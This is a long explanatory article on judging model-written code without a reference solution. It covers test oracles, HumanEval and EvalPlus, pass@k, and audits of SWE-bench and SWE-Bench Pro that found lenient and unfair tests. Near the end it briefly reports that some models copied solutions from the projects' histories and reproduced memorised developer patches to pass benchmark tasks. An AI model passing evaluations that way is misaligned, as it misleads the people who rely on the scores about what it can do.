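# Judging model-written code without a reference solution: HumanEval, EvalPlus and the oracle problem

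## Correctness, specifications and the test oracle

Large language models write programs from descriptions in ordinary language. Researchers use benchmarks to measure how well they do this. A benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a way to mark the answers prepared in advance. HumanEval, one of the most widely used, is a set of 164 short Python tasks from OpenAI. Each task comes with a description, some tests and a reference solution, which is a program that the benchmark's makers take as correct.

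Someone who asks a model for a program in ordinary work has none of this. If they already had a correct program, they would have little reason to ask for another. Software testers were asking how much such a person can find out about a program decades before language models existed, and most of the vocabulary for the question comes from them.

### Correctness needs a specification

A program is correct or incorrect only relative to a specification, which describes in prose or a formal language what the program should do. In HumanEval's task 58, the specification is a single line, "Return sorted unique common elements for two lists", followed by two examples. In Hugging Face's copy of the benchmark, one example gives [2, 3] as the answer for the lists [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2]. The reference solution compares every element of one list with every element of the other, collects the matches in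 a set, which removes duplicates, and sorts the result.

ChatGPT wrote a program for this task that looks just as good. It collected the right elements and sorted them, but its last line converted them to a set, and a Python set does not preserve order. The program passed all four of HumanEval's tests for the task. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) found the error with EvalPlus, their extension of the benchmark, using an input where both lists are [6, 8, 1] and the correct answer is [1, 6, 8].

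The original tests missed the fault by luck. In the standard Python interpreter, a small set has eight slots, and a whole number normally goes into the slot that matches its remainder when divided by eight. Python reads the slots from first to last, so 2, 3 and 4 come out in ascending order, but 8 has remainder zero and comes out ahead of 1 and 6. None of HumanEval's four tests has an 8 in both lists.

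If the word "sorted" were removed from the specification, the ChatGPT program would be correct without any change to its code. The specification also leaves the correct behaviour undefined for some inputs. If both lists contain a number and a word, for example, the reference solution stops with an error because Python cannot sort the two together, and two careful programmers could reasonably disagree about whether it should. Liu and colleagues found such vagueness to be common in benchmark descriptions, which often omit which inputs are allowed or how errors should be handled. Bernot (1991) builds this dependence on the specification into the theory of testing, in which a set of test data cannot be assessed without a means of deciding whether the program behaves correctly with respect to its specification.

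### The two halves of a test case

A test case consists of an input and the output that a correct program would give for it. The input is usually much easier to produce than the output. In their 2015 survey, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues report that nearly four decades of research have brought many significant advances in generating inputs automatically, but that none of these advances helps with checking what the program does with the inputs.

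Task 58 gives an idea of the gap. There are 1,111 lists of at most three digits, counting the empty list, which makes 1,234,321 pairs. A laptop can run the ChatGPT program on every pair in a few seconds. A person who took ten seconds to write down each expected output would need about 143 days, working nonstop. A short program could produce the expected outputs instead, but it would be a second solution to task 58, and somebody would have to check that it was correct.

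Language models that write complete test cases can still get the expected outputs wrong. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) had two small open models write test cases for 114 competitive-programming tasks, and ran the inputs on three previously accepted programs for each task. One model produced at least one input on which all three programs agreed for 112 tasks, and the other did so for 93. On such inputs, the models' expected outputs matched the agreed answer only 27.79% and 50.12% of the time, respectively. Models of that size are a poor guide to the strongest current ones, and agreement among three accepted programs is good evidence of the right answer but not proof. Still, the errors are in the expected outputs, which is where one would anticipate them. Writing inputs also takes some care, because a program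 that misbehaves on an input the specification forbids is not incorrect.

### The oracle problem

A test oracle is a procedure that decides whether a program's output for a given input is correct. The oracle problem is the difficulty of deciding this when no practical and trustworthy oracle exists. Barr and colleagues trace the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by William Howden, though Howden himself wrote in 2008 only that the term appeared to start there.

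In 1982 Elaine Weyuker called the programs for which the oracle problem is worst "non-testable". People write these programs to find an answer they don't already have. According to Howden, Weyuker suggested writing a second program, possibly a simpler and slower one, and comparing the two. Davis and Weyuker called this second program a pseudo-oracle. Weyuker also noticed that a tester can often be certain an output is wrong without knowing the right one. The software-testing site DevelopSense gives the example of the cosine function, whose values lie between −1 and 1, so anyone can reject 4.2 as the cosine of 72 without working out the true value.

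Barr and colleagues define an oracle *D* as a partial function from a record of what the tester did and observed, *a*, to true or false. It is partial because it gives no verdict for some records. They compare it with an ideal oracle *G*, the ground truth, which always gives the right verdict but is available only in trivial cases. *D* is sound if *D(a)* implies *G(a)*, so that it never accepts wrong behaviour, and complete if *G(a)* implies *D(a)*, so that it never rejects right behaviour. In general, an oracle cannot be both sound and complete.

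Howden's later distinction between necessity and sufficiency oracles is easier to work with. A necessity oracle checks a property that every correct output must have, so it can show that an output is wrong but not that it is right. For a program that merges two sorted files, the length of the output must equal the sum of the input lengths. A sufficiency oracle recognises some correct outputs and leaves the rest undecided. If one of the files is empty, for example, the output is correct when it equals the other file. In task 58, the requirement that every element of the output appear in both lists would be a necessity oracle, and the rule that an empty input list requires an empty output would be a sufficiency oracle for the inputs it covers.

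Weak oracles of this kind can find bugs with surprisingly little effort. Howden tried one on a program that read account records in order and added up the payments for each account. The program did not detect a change of account when the last record in a group was not a payment, so it carried one customer's subtotal into the next customer's. Howden generated every sequence of up to three accounts with one to three records each, and checked only that the output held one total for each account with payments and one item for each record that was not a payment. These two counts exposed the bug easily, and Howden judged them simpler, less work and more effective than writing a second version of the program. They worked because the bug changed the number of totals. If the program had printed the right number of totals with the wrong sums, both checks would have passed.

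Most methods of judging model-written code are weaker than a full oracle. Here, a check is any method of accepting or rejecting a program without a reference solution. Its detection rate is the share of wrong programs it rejects, and its false-alarm rate is the share of correct programs it rejects. A low detection rate can come from the test inputs rather than from a bad oracle. In HumanEval's tests for task 58, for example, all four expected outputs are right, but the ChatGPT program passed because the inputs did not expose its error.

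### Four kinds of oracle

Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications on test oracles from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them by where the verdict comes from. The largest group, with 317 publications, deals with specified oracles, which check a program against a formal specification. The specification may be a mathematical model of the whole system or a few assertions in the code, such as a postcondition, which states what must hold between input and output when the program finishes. The main obstacle is that the specification usually does not exist. Where it does, it may omit important behaviour or describe results so abstractly that they are hard to match with the program's actual output.

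Derived oracles (245 publications) take their information from sources such as another version of the program, its documentation or a record of past runs. They include Weyuker's pseudo-oracle; N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and a vote decides between their outputs; and metamorphic relations, which link the outputs for two related inputs. For example, if a program computes *e* to the power *x*, its results for 0.3 and −0.3 must multiply to 1, and a tester can check this without knowing either correct value. Errors in the source can carry over into a derived oracle. The tool Daikon, for instance, monitors a program's runs and proposes rules that held in all of them, but if the program was wrong during those runs, the rules may describe the mistake.

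An implicit oracle needs no knowledge of the task. It checks for behaviour that is wrong in nearly any program, such as a crash or a memory leak. Because it applies to every input, it works well with fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of random inputs. It is almost no use on task 58, where the ChatGPT program runs to the end but returns the elements in the wrong order.

When no other oracle is available, a person looks at the output and decides whether it is correct. Barr and colleagues count 56 publications on this case, and most of the work they describe tries to make the person's job smaller or easier, by reducing the number of tests or making the inputs more readable. One group they cite found that people judged outputs faster and more accurately when the test strings resembled real language. People still make mistakes, however. In another study the survey cites, people who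 reviewed the rules that Daikon had proposed for a set of Java programs misclassified half of the incorrect ones. The survey notes in passing that one could argue the human oracle is correct by definition, because the program is supposed to do what some person wants. That may be true of the person's considered wishes, but it poorly describes the judgments people make in practice.

The survey predates code-writing language models, but its scheme fits them fairly well. Several programs that a model writes for the same task could serve as pseudo-oracles if they are independent enough, and a model judge, a language model asked whether a program is correct, takes the place of the human.

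### Two limits

Even with unlimited resources, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it is correct, for example whether it computes the function in task 58. This follows from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 proof that every non-trivial property of what programs do is undecidable. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it, and computing a given function is such a property.

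Suppose an algorithm could decide whether any given program solves task 58 correctly. For any program *P* and input *w*, we can write a new program that runs *P* on *w*, discards the result, and then solves task 58 by the reference method. The new program is correct exactly when *P* eventually stops on *w*. The algorithm could therefore decide whether any program stops on any input, which Alan Turing showed no algorithm can do.

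This rules out a universal method, but a person or a tool may still prove that a particular program is correct, and a tool may handle many programs if it can return "unknown" for the rest. Another option is to drop the requirement that a program be correct on all inputs. Citing Rice's theorem as their reason, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025) instead ask, in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, whether a program is correct on a typical input, one drawn at random from a distribution that represents expected use.

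Testing can address that weaker question, with a confidence that we can calculate. Suppose that a program fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs in the distribution. It passes *n* independent random tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* for large *n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After *n* random inputs without a failure, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This means that if the true rate were 3/*n* or higher, all *n* tests would pass at most about one time in twenty. Valentin and colleagues use the same arithmetic to bound incoherence, the probability that two programs sampled for one task give different outputs on a random input.

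If a program passes 300 random tests without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes three million tests. These figures use the approximation 3/n, which is poor when the number of tests, n, is small. The exact formula shows that passing four random tests would only put the rate below 53%. HumanEval's four tests for task 58 don't support even that bound, because someone chose them by hand rather than at random.

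The rule also holds only if an oracle has judged all *n* outputs correctly. Three hundred runs without a crash put a bound only on the crash rate, and that bound applies only to the distribution that supplied the inputs. Python's standard interpreter always iterates over a set of whole numbers from 0 to 7 in ascending order, so a generator that drew its lists from those numbers alone would never expose the fault in the ChatGPT program. After a million clean runs, the rule would put the failure rate below three in a million. That bound is correct for those lists, where the true rate is zero, but it doesn't show how the program behaves on lists that include an 8.

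## How HumanEval and EvalPlus decide that a program is correct

HumanEval runs each model-written program and checks what it returns. Researchers used to score such code mainly by how closely its text matched a reference solution. A common measure was BLEU, which comes from machine translation and counts the short runs of words that two texts share. Matching text is a poor test of correctness because a correct program can look nothing like the reference, and a wrong one may differ from it by a single character. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced HumanEval, tested BLEU on programs written by Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. On four random tasks, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped considerably.

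### HumanEval's hand-written tests

Each of HumanEval's 164 tasks has a signature, which gives a Python function's name and arguments, and a docstring, which describes what the function should do and usually includes an example or two. The model is given these, but not the reference solution or the tests, and writes the rest of the function. Chen and colleagues wrote all the tasks by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub's public code, which already included solutions to many existing programming problems. The tasks vary a good deal in difficulty. A Codex model with 12 billion parameters passed 90% of the time when asked to add one to every number in a list, but only 0.5% of the time on a task that involves undoing a simple scrambling of a string.

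HumanEval's software runs the finished program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that protects the rest of the machine from faulty or malicious code. It then checks the program against a list of assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error unless some condition holds. In task 58, for example, one assertion requires the answer [2, 3] for the lists [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2]. The program passes if it satisfies every assertion within three seconds.

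HumanEval makes almost no use of the reference solution when judging a program. Somebody typed the expected answer, such as [2, 3], into the test, and the software compares the program's output with it. Liu and colleagues note four exceptions, such as a task to add two numbers, where the tests draw about a hundred random inputs and compute the right answer for each. These four raise the average number of tests per task from 7.3 to 9.6. For the other 160 tasks, HumanEval's oracle is a short list of inputs with known answers, and it cannot be used to check the program on any other input.

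MBPP, another early benchmark of short Python tasks, has even fewer tests per problem. Each of its 974 crowdsourced problems has three test cases.

### Estimating pass@k

A model's output is partly random, so the same model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Chen and colleagues therefore report pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled programs passes all of a task's tests. To estimate it, they draw *n* = 200 programs per task, count the number *c* that pass, and calculate how often a random selection of *k* from the 200 would include a passing one. The estimate would vary much more if they drew only *k* programs per task and checked whether any passed.

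Write C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* programs from *n*. Since *n* − *c* programs failed, C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of these selections contain only failures. The share with at least one passing program is

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

and the benchmark score is the average of this over all tasks. Suppose that two of five programs pass and *k* is 2. There are ten possible pairs, and three of them consist of two failures, so the estimate is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. For *k* = 1 the formula reduces to *c*/*n*, the plain share of programs that pass, which is 0.4 here.

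Treating *c*/*n* as the true probability of passing and computing 1 − (1 − *c*/*n*)ᵏ gives an estimate that is too low on average. In the example, it gives 0.64. The first formula avoids this bias. Suppose that each program passes independently with probability *p*. The probability that all *k* programs in a given selection fail is then (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The ratio in the first formula is the share of all selections in which every program failed, so its expected value is also (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Chen and colleagues prove the same result by expanding the binomial sum.

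The shortcut raises an estimated failure rate to the power *k*. This function curves upward, so overestimates of the failure rate raise the result more than underestimates lower it, and the average is above (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With *p* = 0.5, *n* = 5 and *k* = 2, the true pass@k is 0.75, but the shortcut averages 0.70. The gap can be larger when *k* is large. If only one of 200 programs passes, half of all selections of 100 include it, so the formula gives 0.5, while the shortcut gives 0.39.

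Chen and colleagues point out that, for *k* above 1, pass@k measures the best of *k* programs as picked by an oracle, someone who already knows the tests, while a person using a model for autocomplete has no tests. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions, solved 37.7% of the tasks with one program per task and 77.5% with 100 programs per task and the tests to choose among them. Choosing the program to which the model assigned the highest average log-probability, which needs no tests, raised the share solved from 37.7% to 44.5%, about a sixth of the gain achieved with the tests.

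### How EvalPlus produces more tests

EvalPlus keeps HumanEval's tasks and replaces its small test suites with much larger ones. To start, Liu and colleagues gave ChatGPT each task's reference solution and a few of its existing test inputs, and asked for inputs that would be hard to handle. Three such prompts produced about 30 seed inputs per task. ChatGPT can meet conditions that a random generator would rarely satisfy, such as a string being a palindrome. It did not have to supply the expected outputs.

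Thousands of requests to ChatGPT would have been slow and expensive, so an ordinary program generates the remaining inputs. It picks an input from the pool at random and alters it according to its type. It raises or lowers a number by one. In a list, it may remove, repeat or add an item, or alter an item by the same rules. In a string, it removes, repeats or changes a fragment. The program also reuses pieces of earlier inputs, and it returns each valid new input to the pool, where it may pick and alter that input again.

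In task 58, for example, mutation can expose an error in the ChatGPT program. If the mutation step copies the 8 from [5, 3, 2, 8] into [3, 2], the correct answer becomes [2, 3, 8], but the program returns [8, 2, 3].

Some altered inputs break the assumptions of the task, such as −1 for a function that expects a positive number. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote contracts for 83 of the 164 tasks. A contract is a condition, such as *n* > 0, that every input must satisfy, and the pipeline discards inputs that violate it. Writing one involves some judgment about what a vague description allows, because the contract should spare correct programs from meaningless tests without removing inputs that could reveal real errors.

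EvalPlus gets the expected outputs for the remaining inputs from a reference solution. In this method, called differential testing, the software runs the model's program and the reference on the same input and compares the results. They must match exactly, except that decimal numbers may differ by a small tolerance, normally one millionth. The model's program must also finish within 200 milliseconds or four times the reference's running time, whichever is longer, so a correct program with a slow algorithm can fail.

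Liu and colleagues allowed an hour per task to produce 1,000 additional inputs. The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, averages 764.1 tests per task, with a range of 12 to 1,100. The original HumanEval averages 9.6.

The team showed that most of these tests are redundant by cutting the suites down. They first kept just enough tests to run every branch of the reference solution that the full suite runs, a branch being one outcome of a decision in the code. This left 11.3 tests per task, on which GPT-4 scored 86.0%, compared with 88.4% on the original HumanEval and 76.2% on the full HumanEval+. They then kept just enough tests to reject every wrong program that other models had written. This left 13.8 tests per task and lowered GPT-4's score to 78.7%. Tests chosen using other models' mistakes were therefore much better at finding GPT-4's errors than tests chosen to cover every branch.

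### What happened to the scores

Liu and colleagues tested 26 models on both versions of the benchmark. The table shows pass@1 in percent for some of them. With greedy decoding, the model takes the most probable next word fragment at each step, so it writes one fixed program per task. The sampled scores come from 200 randomly sampled programs per task.

| Model | HumanEval, greedy | HumanEval+, greedy | HumanEval, sampled | HumanEval+, sampled |
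|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 | not tested | not tested |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 | 69.4 | 62.5 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B | 73.2 | 64.6 | 61.6 | 54.5 |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 71.3 | 67.1 | 71.6 | 67.0 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 51.8 | 42.7 | 52.0 | 43.1 |
| InCoder 6.7B | 15.9 | 12.2 | 15.6 | 12.4 |

GPT-4's fall from 88.4% to 76.2% is a drop from 145 tasks to 125, so about one in seven of its programs that passed HumanEval's own tests was wrong.

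The paper's abstract reports that HumanEval+ reduces pass@k by up to 19.3–28.9%. These are relative reductions, not percentage points. With greedy decoding, the largest relative reduction is 23.1%, for InCoder, which lost six of its 26 solved tasks, a drop of only 3.7 percentage points. GPT-4 has the largest absolute drop in the greedy results, at 12.2 points, which is a relative reduction of 13.8% (the paper's text prints 13.1%).

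Liu and colleagues also found that the better tests changed the order of some models. On HumanEval with greedy decoding, WizardCoder-CodeLlama tied with ChatGPT, and Phind-CodeLlama was slightly behind. On HumanEval+, both beat ChatGPT. The evidence for this new ranking is much weaker than the evidence for the general fall in scores. WizardCoder's lead over ChatGPT is only two tasks out of 164. In the sampled results, which are based on far more programs, the three models keep the same order on both benchmarks, with WizardCoder well behind ChatGPT.

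These scores are now out of date, and developers of the strongest models have turned to benchmarks built on whole software projects, but researchers still use HumanEval+ as a convenient standard for controlled experiments. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) used it in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* to test how the wording of a request affects five older OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini. They varied the output format, the role assigned to the model and the urgency of the message in 22,140 evaluations. On GPT-4o-mini, one combination of the three lowered the score by 12.2 points more than their separate effects would predict, which is as large as the full drop for GPT-4 reported in EvalPlus.

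The oracle also includes the software that extracts the program from the model's answer before any test runs. In Jadhav and colleagues' experiment, when a model returned code inside JSON, a common format for structured data, the line breaks were often encoded twice. The researchers had to convert them back, because otherwise nearly every program failed, including correct ones.

### Errors in the reference solutions

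Differential testing relies on a correct reference solution. Liu and colleagues wrote their own solutions to the HumanEval tasks, compared them with the original references, and found defects in 18 of the originals, or 11% of the tasks. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow on inputs of reasonable size.

Task 124 asks for a function, `valid_date`, that decides whether a date is valid. For the months with 30 days, the reference returns False if this condition holds:

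`month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30`

The programmer meant to reject a date if the month is one of these four and the day is either below 1 or above 30. But Python evaluates "and" before "or", so it treats "day > 30" as a separate condition that applies to every month. The function therefore wrongly rejects 12-31-1999, along with the 31st of every other month that has one. Brackets around the two conditions on the day would fix it.

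None of HumanEval's tests for `valid_date` exposed the precedence error in the reference solution. The error did little harm in HumanEval, because the tests compare a program's outputs with typed answers, so a correct program still passes. If EvalPlus had used the original reference to supply the expected outputs, every correct program would have failed on 12-31-1999, and a program with the same error would have passed. Adding test inputs would have made this worse, because each one could be another date on which the reference is wrong. Liu and colleagues therefore rewrote and tested all 164 references before using them. Comparing two versions of a reference reveals only where they disagree, so an error in both would have survived.

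Similar discrepancies occur in working software. Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, asked three models to reproduce 212 changes that people had made to eight open-source C projects. One change added a function to jansson, a library for JSON data. Its description says that the function returns the number of elements in an object, or 0 if the argument is not an object. For a non-object, the human version instead returns −1, which C converts to a very large positive number because the function's return type does not allow negative values. All three models followed the description and returned 0. Their code had other faults and did not compile, but even a repaired version would have failed a comparison with the human one. That failure would be justified if the specification is the existing code, but not if it is the description.

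### Project tests as an oracle

Benchmarks built on whole projects take most of their oracle from the projects themselves. The best known, SWE-bench, appeared in 2023 with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, which is a user's bug report or feature request. A developer resolved the issue with a pull request, a proposed change that usually includes a code patch and new tests. The model receives the issue and the project as it stood before the change, and writes its own patch. SWE-bench then runs tests that failed before the developer's patch and passed after it, and tests that should pass both before and after.

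The developer's patch is the reference solution, but as in HumanEval, the tests decide whether a program is correct. Many of the original SWE-bench tasks had vague descriptions or unfair tests. Experienced engineers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers per task, and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) then presented a cleaner subset of 500. Scores on this subset soon became standard in announcements of new models.

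Developers normally write the tests in a pull request to confirm that their own patch works, and they have no reason to anticipate other patches for the same issue. These tests may accept a wrong patch because they check too little, or reject a correct one because they require details that are not in the issue. Auditors have found many cases of both errors.

### Wrong patches that pass

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, took passing SWE-bench Verified patches from three tools and ran the rest of each project's tests on them. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed.

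Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff to find errors that none of the developers' tests caught. It uses a language model to write tests that pass with one of two patches and fail with the other. It found that 29.6% of the models' passing patches behaved differently from the developers' patches. Many of these differences are harmless, so Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 22 certainly wrong. From this they estimated that 11.0% of all passing patches were wrong, and that counting them as correct had inflated the tools' scores by a little over six percentage points.

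One of the wrong patches concerned sympy, a mathematics library. When a certain setting was off, sympy failed to create ordinary points in the plane and gave an error that their coordinates were imaginary. The developer corrected the check for imaginary numbers, whereas the model's patch skipped it whenever the setting was off. The error disappeared and the tests passed, but the library would now accept points with imaginary coordinates.

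Other audits give different figures. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual review of 251 patches from a GPT-4-based agent, which found that 12.75% were wrong but passed. *UTBoost* (2025) added model-written tests to SWE-bench and repaired the software that reads the test results. It identified 169 patches on SWE-bench Verified that had passed in error, and correcting them changed 24.4% of leaderboard positions. The top two agents fell from 55% and 54.2% to a tie at 53.6%.

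*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough attempt so far, collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 wrote tests for each task, then added more to cover any untested code connected with the developer's patch. It also wrote deliberately faulty patches designed to pass the existing tests, and new tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the collected patches (19.78%), whereas UTBoost's tests had rejected only 105 of them. The leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

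Much of the improvement came from the deliberately faulty patches. GPT-5's first set of tests exposed wrong patches on 190 of the 500 tasks. Extending the tests to untested code raised the number to only 198, whereas the tests aimed at faulty patches brought it to 251. EvalPlus reported a similar result on HumanEval, where tests that ran every branch of the code caught few of GPT-4's errors.

Stronger tests can also be unfair. Yu and colleagues inspected the results by hand and found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required peculiarities of the developer's patch. They corrected those tests before reporting their results. Leaving out the 53 tasks still gives 1,683 rejected patches, or about 15%. That is perhaps the safer figure, although it also depends on the team's judgment that the tests for the other 447 tasks are fair.

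Their leading example shows how hard that judgment can be. An issue in Django, a framework for building websites, asked for a change in how Django passes a database password to another program. The developer's patch converts the password to text first. The original tests used only text passwords, so they accepted 25 patches that omit the conversion and fail if the password is a number. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong. But the issue, as they summarise it, does not mention numeric passwords, so someone who took it as the whole specification could say that the new test requires behaviour nobody asked for.

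### Right patches that fail

OpenAI treats such tests as a defect. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious problems in the tests or the description of 82 tasks (59.4%).

In 49 tasks the tests were too narrow, meaning they required a particular implementation. In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the solution must make diagrams show the types that programmers have declared. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the developer created but the issue doesn't mention. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before any test of its behaviour can run.

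The tests for another 26 tasks checked features outside the description. In one task, the developer's pull request had fixed three faults in a sympy function. The description mentions only one of them, but the tests cover all three, and models often fixed the described fault and failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies to tasks that a strong model often failed, where unfair tests are to be expected, so it is weak evidence about the other 362. Even so, the 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If none of them could be solved from the description alone, the highest attainable score would be 83.6%, and the best reported score had already reached 80.9%.

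A model can pass an unfair test if it has memorized the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers considered nearly impossible. One required a new Django parameter, `edit_only`, which the issue did not specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of some developers' patches from memory. On tasks like these, a test that rejects correct solutions because they differ from the developers' patch favours models that saw the patch during training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

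### The same faults in SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro has longer tasks in several programming languages, and it was much harder at first. GPT-5 had the highest score, 23.3%, in *SWE-Bench Pro*, a summary from Scale Labs, the company behind the benchmark. But harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 of the benchmark's tasks, scores fell by 16.46 points on average, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified.

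One day after OpenAI's recommendation, the LessWrong forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* described an audit of 100 random tasks, done with the help of the model Claude. Lenient tests were among the most common faults. In one task, users with an invitation were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but every test supplied an email address.

Another task, from the project flipt, had tests that required the wrong behaviour. Flipt has an operator that should return true when a value is not in a list. The developers mistakenly made it do the opposite and later corrected it, but the benchmark uses the tests from before the correction. For the value 3 and a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4, the tests require false. As with the original `valid_date`, a correct program's output differs from the oracle's, but here the error is in the expected outputs that decide the verdict,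 so the benchmark rejects the correct program.

OpenAI did its own audit later in 2026, after the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks for review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate group of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

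The two groups of reviewers differed most over tests that check too little. Engineers named these as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Even the higher figure may be too low, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and lenient tests produce few failures.

### Test results and maintainers' decisions

Another way to assess a project's tests is to compare their results with the judgments of the project's maintainers. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, did this in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches from five models released between 2024 and 2025. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch (accept it into the project) without knowing whether a person or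 a model had written it.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for this strictness. Even then, the share of tasks on which a model's patch would be merged was about 24 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches.

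Maintainers also rejected patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, so this does not mean that half of the passing patches are incorrect. The models also could not revise their patches after a review, as human contributors normally would. Some rejected patches did fail to solve the issue or broke other code, and only those rejections bear on whether the tests are a good oracle.

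The other 31 patches had failed the tests, and METR included them to check whether the tests were unfair. These patches covered 27 issues, and maintainers found a valid patch for only one of those issues (3.7%). OpenAI's figure of 59.4% is much higher, but OpenAI had selected tasks that its model often failed, and patches for a task with unfair tests can still be wrong for other reasons. METR's sample is also small. One case in 27 is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, which is above the 16.4% of the benchmark that OpenAI's 82 flawed tasks represent.

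## Why a benchmark score cannot vouch for a single program

Suppose a model solves 90% of a benchmark's tasks, and someone then asks it for a program that nobody has written before. We can give that program a 90% chance of being correct only under assumptions that often fail. Even when they hold, the estimate uses no information about the program itself.

### From an average to one program

A benchmark score is an average over a fixed set of tasks. It doesn't determine how likely the model is to solve one particular task, which is what the user needs to know. A model can score 90% by solving each task nine times out of ten, or by always solving 90 tasks out of 100 and never solving the other ten. Real models fall between these extremes, as Codex's uneven results on HumanEval showed.

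The average can still serve as a prior probability, an estimate made before anyone examines the program. It is sensible if the new task resembles a random draw from the benchmark, but it varies greatly between benchmarks. In *The Capability Frontier* (2026), the best single model scored 97.4% on the Python tasks of HumanEval-X, a multilingual version of HumanEval. The best score was 86.2% on MBPP, 79.1% on problems from the practice site LeetCode, and 35.8% on BigCodeBench, whose tasks use a wide range of software libraries. The user has to decide which of these the new task resembles, and it may resemble none of them. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code* (2026) notes that most benchmarks consist of problems that a single short function can solve, which is far from ordinary programming.

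Even a well-chosen prior doesn't give a user the tests and reference solutions that decided whether each benchmark program was correct. *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) considers a user who has only the specification, with no test cases, examples or feedback. The model's benchmark score is the same whether that user's program is right or wrong.

### Turbulence: nearly identical questions

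If a benchmark average misled only because new tasks differ from old ones, it should become a good guide once the tasks are similar enough. *Turbulence* (Honarvar, van der Wilk and Donaldson, 2023) tested models on almost identical questions. It uses 60 question templates with blanks for numbers or characters, such as one for summing all even integers in a list from index *p1* to index *p2*. Filling in each template 100 ways gave 6,000 questions, and each model answered every question five times. Each template has its own oracle, which combines fixed tests with a comparison against a reference solution on random inputs. A template's variants differ only in the values, so they should all be about equally hard.

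At temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's output most repeatable, 84.79% of GPT-4's answers passed. It solved 26 templates completely and three not at all. In 24 others it solved some variants but failed at least one on all five attempts. The distribution of scores shows that GPT-4 was right at least 90% of the time on 15 or more of those 24 templates. So even a user who knows that GPT-4 solves nine in ten variants of their question cannot tell whether theirs is one of the exceptions.

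In one template, the task is to write a function that adds up the first *p* positive multiples of a given integer. A small version of Meta's CodeLlama wrote a correct program in all five attempts with *p* = 51 and in none of five with *p* = 56. The published incorrect program adds up the multiples between 1 and 56 instead of the first 56 multiples. For the integer 10, it returns 150, but the correct answer is 15,960.

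At temperature zero the five attempts are nearly identical, so five failures are not much stronger evidence than one. In a larger follow-up, *The "Question Neighbourhood" Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson tested 22 models, none of which solved every template. The follow-up includes examples at normal settings, where the attempts do differ. In one, they asked Llama-3.1-405B to count the submatrices of a matrix that contain exactly *p* integers. All five programs were correct for *p* = 107, and all five were wrong for *p* = 111. One of the wrong programs counted only the nonzero entries.

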